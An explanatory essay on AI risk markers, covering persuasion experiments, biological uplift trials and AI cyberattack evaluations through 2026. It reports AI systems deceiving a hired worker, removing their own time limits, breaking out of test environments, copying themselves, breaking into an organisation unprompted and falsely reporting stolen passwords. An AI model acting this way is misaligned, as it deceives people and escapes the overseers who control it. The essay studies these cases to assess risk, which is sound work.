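In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps. They chose a question that would separate their views within a few years: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

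In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. A single event that both men thought unlikely doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

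They had disagreed about how fast AI would progress, and the gold medal was evidence about that. Neither had said that a gold medal would make AI dangerous. The models' other abilities did not catch up with their mathematics. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol still did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games under the standard conditions.

### Persuasion

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general, which could lead to some strange outcomes. The first half of his forecast has held up well, at least for text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed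 it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it a further 4.6 points. Most of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

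The debaters couldn't match the AI's speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

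The AI could also persuade people to give money. Each participant in the last experiment had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

These effects were large for a ten- or fifteen-minute chat, but they mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also volunteers who were paid to stay in the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get people's attention first.

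Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They had criticised an earlier test in which people could give away a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity anyway. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus, so the new results don't refute their prediction. But the results are evidence against the broader idea behind it, that skilled people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

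### Lying, editing code and leaving a test

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to reach its goals, do things its makers never intended, edit its own code and break out of its test environment. He observes that AI systems had done all of these by 2024.

AI systems did lie, but crudely. Alexander counts chatbots' made-up facts as lies, since training rewards answers that people rate highly, and researchers have found signs inside the models that distinguish true statements from false ones. A clearer case came from a test before GPT-4's release in 2023. The model told a worker it had hired online that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The testers had set up the situation and carried out some of the steps for the model.

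When experiments run by Sakana's AI Scientist exceeded their time limit, the system changed the code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, a programmer who looked into the case, found a mundane explanation for what sounds like a system throwing off its restrictions. The system included a coding tool that sends error messages to a language model to get a fix. The error was that the program had run out of time, and the obvious fix was to allow more time.

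Testers asked OpenAI's o1 to get the contents of a protected file on another computer, but a set-up mistake had left that computer unreachable. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, which gave it more access than the testers intended, and got the file from there. OpenAI called this benign, because a system administrator might do much the same, but added that it showed elements of power-seeking. The model's hacking skills were still modest. It could solve some challenges designed for high-school students but not those for college students.

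### Self-copying

In March 2024 scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Beijing that proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In December a team at Fudan University announced that two open models had crossed that line. Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in half of its trials, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%.

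The team had told the models to copy themselves, and had given them tools and a computer that already held their files. To really escape, a system would have to get hold of its files, find another computer, pay for it or break into it, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. The UK's AI Security Institute tested these abilities separately in a set of tasks called RepliBench, published in April 2025. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

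In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself without being told to. The 60% is an average over tasks, so it isn't the chance that a model would complete all of them in a row.

### Why no catastrophe followed

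This table sets out how far AI systems have passed each marker and what they lacked.

| Marker | What people took it as a sign of | How far AI passed it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzles | Common sense | Over 90% by November 2019 | Almost every other ability, at that time |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level AI approaching | Public service in some cities by 2025 | Driving wherever a person can |
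| AI doctors | Human-level AI approaching | Text interviews with actors | Most of the job, and some image reading |
| Framing learning problems | Human-level AI approaching | Partly, in 2024 | Judgement about what is worth studying |
| Turing test | Human-level AI already here | Five-minute version in 2025 | Proof against expert questioning |
| Olympiad gold | Fast progress | Five of six problems in July 2025 | The hardest problem, and skill at simple games |
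| Persuasion | Power over opinion | Better than experts, in text | Lasting effects and access to an audience |
| Lying | Danger | Clumsy cases from 2023 | Skill at keeping up a deception |
| Editing its own code, leaving a test | Danger | Isolated cases in 2024 | Strong hacking skills, and a reason to go further |
| Self-copying | Danger | With people's help in 2024 | Passing identity checks and staying online |

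Of these markers, jaggedness best explains the pronoun puzzles. A person who can work out what "it" refers to in a sentence can also plan a project and hold down a job, but a system that could do so in 2019 could do little else. Missing abilities also explain why self-copying hasn't led to an escape, but this is less reassuring because models fail at only a few of the necessary steps and have been getting better at them quickly.

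Mathematics doesn't need this explanation, since a gold medal was never a reason to expect harm. The Turing test was passed in an easy version, with short chats and untrained judges. In the persuasion test, the opponents could hardly have been stronger, but the task was to shift opinions about policy by a few points, and even that effect mostly disappeared.

Lack of motive or opportunity fits the episodes with Sakana and o1. Nothing suggests that either system was trying to do anything except finish its task, and o1 had nothing further to gain once it had the file. This explanation is much weaker for abilities that people can misuse, because the people supply the motive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters.

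It is harder to say how much safeguards have contributed, because the attacks they prevent usually leave no public trace. Safeguards can't explain why the two self-copying models in the Fudan experiment didn't spread, since anyone can download those models and run them without the developer's supervision. Test environments have not reliably contained AI agents since then either, and in 2026 agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations.

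Narayanan and Kapoor would emphasise slow deployment. They distinguish between what AI can do, the products people build with it, and how far those products change the way people work. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Deployment in medicine is even slower, for good reason. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

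Slow deployment is a good explanation for the safety of self-driving cars and AI doctors so far, since they can't cause many accidents until many people rely on them, but it explains less about misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can use a new system safely, whereas a fraudster only needs access to a chatbot and doesn't care whether it is reliable. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so slow deployment can't be the main reason why persuasive AI has not caused a disaster.

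The remaining possibility is that the harm hasn't happened yet. Suppose that passing a marker meant a 10% chance of catastrophe every year from then on. Models solved the pronoun puzzles seven years ago, and the chance of getting through seven years safely would be 48%. Someone who was at first evenly split between this view and the view that the marker meant no danger should now put about 32% on danger. For the Turing test, passed a year and a half ago, the chance of no catastrophe so far would be 85%, and belief in danger should fall only to 46%. For the persuasion results, from the summer of 2026, six months would pass safely 95% of the time, and belief in danger should fall only to 49%. So the lack of catastrophe since the more recent markers is almost no evidence that they were harmless. The risk might also rise as more people use the systems, in which case even seven safe years would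 be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

The record offers little reassurance for another reason. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2017 that researchers are unsure how much intelligence each task requires, and that AI will tend to first do the tasks whose difficulty they most overestimated. If eight of ten markers require broad ability and the other two have shortcuts that nobody has noticed, AI will probably pass those two first. They will look like false alarms, but that would show very little about the other eight.

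### Revising a marker or moving the goalposts

Each time AI passes a marker, some people decide it was a bad marker, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first group by comparing them to mountaineers, who aren't cheating if they reach what looked like the summit, find a higher peak behind it, and keep climbing. Researchers often can't see what a test leaves out until a system has passed it.

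The way people choose markers adds to the problem. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they define milestones by narrow skills such as passing exams. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would meet this standard by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is little help in predicting whether AI will replace professional workers.

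A revision is justified when people have learned something that changes how likely the marker was to appear without the thing it was meant to indicate. Alexander gives an example from his philosophy classes in about 2004. Many philosophers thought that if a computer said it was conscious without being programmed to, it probably was. Language models learn from text written by people, who often describe their own consciousness. A model would therefore make the same claim whether it was conscious or not, so the claim has lost most of its value as evidence, whether or not anyone likes that conclusion.

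An objection is also more credible if somebody raised it before the result. Hofstadter explained what was wrong with the pronoun puzzles eight years before a model solved them, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected to donation tests before the results with Save the Children came out. An objection that appears only afterward deserves more suspicion, especially if it sets a standard that people don't meet. One example would be dismissing AI persuasion because its effect mostly wears off, when the human experts' effect wore off almost completely and few people had concluded that human persuasion was harmless. The fading is a good reason to expect less damage from a single conversation, but AI still did better than the experts.

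### Whether anyone will notice the signs

Etzioni believed that once a canary died there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on what AI must not do. Until then, he thought, worrying about superintelligence would distract people from existing problems such as biased credit scoring. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argued that he was contradicting himself, since systems that could do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level. It compared him to someone who refuses to fund disease control until a local epidemic has started.

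Events since 2020 partly support Etzioni. Seven years after language models solved the pronoun puzzles, they still couldn't do everything that people can. But there was little warning that the puzzles were about to be solved. In 2018 the first program to beat chance on the full standard set scored 57.1%, and less than two years later the best score was over 90%. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have been visibly improving for two decades. Markers differ in how much warning they give, and Etzioni gave no argument for his estimate.

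Yudkowsky took the opposite view in 2017, when he argued that there would be no fire alarm for general AI. He started from an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those seated with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. In Yudkowsky's view, the bell works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

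Yudkowsky expected many signs that general AI was approaching, but he thought all of them would be open to dispute and experts would go on feeling that it was far away until it was nearly finished. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that it wouldn't score 80% or 90% on the pronoun puzzles. The forecast was correct, but AI reached those scores less than a year after the two years ended.

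ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected. Within six months, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Public worry about AI became respectable before general AI existed, which he had thought unlikely. He was right that the signs would remain in dispute, since people still disagree about how near general AI is and what to do about it.

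Alexander raises a different worry. He imagines a time when everybody knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and deceive their makers, and people treat this as one more job for computer security staff. They notice the event, but it no longer frightens them once a real system has done it, because they can see the ordinary mechanism behind it. He admits he can't say this reaction is wrong, since it would have been a mistake to panic when ELIZA held its first conversation.

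Getting used to a behaviour can look the same from outside as learning that it is harmless, but the two call for different evidence. Koppel's account of the Sakana episode is a good reason to think that the system had no hidden aims, but not that the behaviour is safe. A tool that removes a time limit to clear an error might remove a spending limit or a security check for the same reason. How much damage that does depends on what the system can access and how capable it is, and a mundane explanation of its motives doesn't settle either question.

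## Biology: expert test scores and laboratory results

AI models have outscored virologists on a hard virology test since 2025, but in the largest laboratory trial so far they did not clearly help beginners finish the work. The virology test is a *component test*, which measures one skill needed to make a biological weapon. The laboratory trial was an *uplift trial*, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI model's help.

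### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to TIME's *New Lab Partner* (2025), its makers came from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory work but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

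Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker must pick every true statement and no false ones to get the mark. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists who provided the human scores had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could look up anything but could not ask a colleague or a language model. They averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

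The strict marking makes the gap look larger than the difference in knowledge behind it. Suppose every question had six statements. Someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would get 0.78⁶ ≈ 23% of the questions right. Someone who judged each correctly 87% of the time would get 43% right. So a difference of nine percentage points in judging single statements could nearly double the score.

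Models have improved since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 publicly downloadable models on the 107 text-only questions in a version of the test released that July. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. The comparison leaves out the other 172 questions, which require looking at a picture. Models might do worse on those, since even GPT-6 Astra is poor at identifying cells under a microscope.

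### Beginners taking the same test

A model that answers questions correctly may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang, Knight and colleagues therefore gave virology questions to ten people who had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. The participants alternated between working with several mid-2025 models and working with the internet alone. They scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%.

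The researchers used eight sets of biology tasks in all. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the longer ones, which involved programming. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. (The "4.16 times more accurate" in the paper's summary appears to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the accuracies.)

Models working alone often did better than beginners using models. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, experts scored 32.5%, and beginners using models scored 25.3%. Beginners who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some beginners were presumably rejecting correct answers.

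On one long virology task, the models made no clear difference. Beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

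### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of those tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help beginners with physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

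Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, of whom 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without.

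This table sets the beginners' results in the laboratory beside some of their results on a computer.

| Task | Trial | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A design task involving programming | Zhang and colleagues | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% |
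| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five laboratory tasks in one statistical model for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering beginners or more than doubling their chance of success. The researchers put the chance of at least some benefit at about 85%.

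People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

### Why good answers may not lead to good results

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practising or watching others and seldom write down. An experienced biologist can often tell by looking that cells are unhealthy, but would find it hard to describe everything she notices. A model trained mainly on text can provide little of this knowledge. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show things that are hard to describe in writing.

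The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet beginners found it much easier than the researchers had expected, and it was the task where models helped most clearly. The models had more trouble with a task that required exact information about DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to request the right ones. So part of the problem was that the models made mistakes about information that people write down.

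Beginners may also be unable to use good advice when they get it. A beginner whose experiment has failed has to decide which facts matter, describe them in the right vocabulary, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. In a test question, the expert who wrote it has already done the first two. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. Yet heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to ask more questions might not have helped.

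Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

Finally, help with one task does little to get people through the whole sequence if they usually fail at another. People with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells as people without them. If the models had made no difference to the other two core tasks, the share of people completing all three would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

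### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Nine completions are too few to show whether the models helped with the core sequence. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed also expected far more, predicting that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them.

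The researchers later calculated how large an effect a trial with so few successes could detect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been only 73%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

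Another limitation is that most participants' work was done before GPT-5 came out, around the sixth week of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also point out that people are getting better at using AI. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work. A beginner who completed every task would still have been far from able to make a weapon alone.

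Other laboratory evidence is scarce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which beginners attempted a common biological procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The study was too small to produce statistically significant results. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that models are better than PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting experiments, but this again measures the quality of the advice rather than what people can do with it.

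### Planning trials

Developers have also tested whether models help people write plans, which is quicker and safer than having them carry the plans out. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or the same resources plus a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of this kind found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

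Reflection AI ran a planning trial with 2026 models before releasing its model Beam. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten could consult only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, another model that anyone can download. An expert then graded the plans.

Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Yet Beam had scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5% on the text-only virology questions, both more than twice the experts' score. Poor lab technique can't explain these failures because nobody had to handle any equipment. Refusals may explain some of them, especially for Beam, which refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test. The rest are consistent with beginners not knowing what to ask for or being unable to tell when an answer is incomplete.

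Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't establish this because it had very few participants and no comparison group using only the internet. The average also obscures the most worrying result, which is that one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. An attack needs only one capable attacker, so it matters whether that score came from the model, the person's own ability or luck, but a single case can't show which.

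### When the user is a biologist

Beginners are the largest group of potential users, but a trained biologist can supply the laboratory skill that a model lacks. Suppose a project requires both specialist information and laboratory skill, and a model raises anyone's chance of getting the information right from 30% to 90% (these figures are invented).

| User | Chance of succeeding at the laboratory work | Whole project without the model | Whole project with the model |
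|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Biologist | 80% | 24% | 72% |

The model triples both people's chances, but it adds 48 percentage points for the biologist and only 3 for the beginner. In a trial with 77 beginners in each group, there would be about one success on average without the model and three or four with it, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The model's effect would be obvious in a trial of biologists.

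Real biologists may gain less than this because many of them already have the information, or more because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

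A more recent trial, described in Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos Preview, found a clearer effect. Biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic attack as a written exercise. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable. There appears to be no public trial in which trained biologists carried out the laboratory work itself. This is a serious gap because they are the people most likely to lack only the knowledge a model could provide.

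### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy sets separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches *CB-2* if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. CB-2 therefore concerns teams that have money and trained staff but lack these specialists.

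In June 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in a *system card*, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In September it assessed Mythos 5.1 and again placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as before.

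The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the laboratory trial, in which models made no clear difference to completion of the core tasks, because the trial tested models about a year older and its results do not rule out meaningful help. A developer also has reason to add safeguards before anyone has proved them necessary. If a company waited for a significant result from a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, it would probably miss an effect of that size.

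The CB-2 judgement depends on where Anthropic puts the threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. If ConductAtlas describes the change correctly, the new wording sounds harder to meet, and what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers comes close to the old wording. A model below CB-2 may therefore still be very useful to a capable team.

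It is also hard to test whether a model can replace a rare expert. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. It adds that the newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, while Anthropic had to judge at least five models between June and September 2026. Besides the two Mythos models, it assessed Claude Sonnet 5, which it thought would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. It placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological protections as Opus 5.

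## Cyber operations: from isolated skills to complete attacks

Almost every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so a model can attempt a whole attack without the laboratory skills that a biological weapon requires. In 2026, leading models began to complete long simulated attacks. That July, AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents, some of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored only 7.8% the same month on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in the standard set-up.

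### From puzzles to whole networks

Most tests of hacking ability are *capture-the-flag* exercises. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to get the text. Each exercise mainly tests one skill, such as attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its exercises by difficulty, from those suited to a technically trained novice to those that usually take ten years' experience. No model could complete the hardest exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

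A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The 32-step attack on a company network mentioned earlier takes place in AISI's range The Last Ones. The range has about 20 machines in four separate parts, and the attacker starts with access to one part. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

Models that scored about the same on the easier puzzles differed more on the range. Mythos Preview completed over 85% of the exercises at AISI's second-lowest difficulty level, but UC Today notes that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well. On the range, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. This table shows how often models finished AISI's two ranges. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

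| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5, result in May | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten runs, luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six. The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved. They also show how little AISI could conclude from the earlier failure. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI never found out how well it could attack industrial equipment.

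The ranges overstate models' abilities because they have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. But they also understate those abilities, because AISI limited how much text a model could process in each run, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without help once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

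Later tests covered models that anyone can download. The best of these in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzles but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range, so it was four months behind the leading models at single skills and almost seven months behind at complete attacks. On average it kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The answer matters for misuse because a person could help a model past one hard step much more easily than through a long plan.

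### How quickly the tasks got longer

AISI also estimates time horizons, as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it thought the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing just under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, leaves open whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

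Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks of about 16 minutes. If that length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

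For these results, AISI tightly limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The longest task was 12 hours, and most task lengths were experts' estimates rather than measured times. So the test could show that models had risen above the old trend but not by how much.

### Which steps AI makes cheaper

A hacking score does not show a company what to defend, so in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked at which stage of an attack AI would most reduce the time, effort or expertise an attacker needs. They divided an attack into seven standard stages, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. Then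 they used records of past attacks and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most from attackers.

Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 days, 80 of which are spent finding a previously unknown security flaw (these figures are invented). A model that halves the time for everything else saves 10 days, while one that halves the search for the flaw saves 40. Testing how well a model finds such flaws is therefore much more informative about danger than testing any other stage.

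Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished exercises aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including both of the simplest but only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at writing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. It often got small details of commands wrong or kept trying slight variations of a plan that had failed. The researchers concluded that AI at the time would mainly make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

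They had allowed the model only 30 commands per exercise, so a more generous test might have produced higher scores. The conclusion was also soon out of date. Pattern Labs, which supplied the exercises and is now called Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and 52% at evading detection. The exercises were different, so the scores are not comparable with Gemini's, but within 18 months exploiting flaws had gone from the weaker of the two skills to the stronger.

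Astra was barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%, so Astra's abilities are jagged even within hacking. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Attempts have become cheap. One full-length run at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attacker could pay for hundreds of tries, although a real company might notice the first few.

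### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was behind the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack.

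Claude was competent at looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data, but worse at reporting what it had done. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic thought such errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The errors did not stop this campaign, because people were there to check the results and checking was easy. A hacker who tries a made-up password learns within a few seconds that it doesn't work, whereas a made-up legal precedent can go unnoticed until it reaches a judge. So models' tendency to invent things, which makes them unreliable for much office work, is much less of an obstacle to attacking computer networks.

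Apart from its high degree of automation, the campaign fits what Rodriguez and colleagues predicted. The hackers relied mostly on existing tools, and AI mainly helped them work faster and handle more targets. The figures are Anthropic's own, and other companies' models may have been involved in unreported attacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

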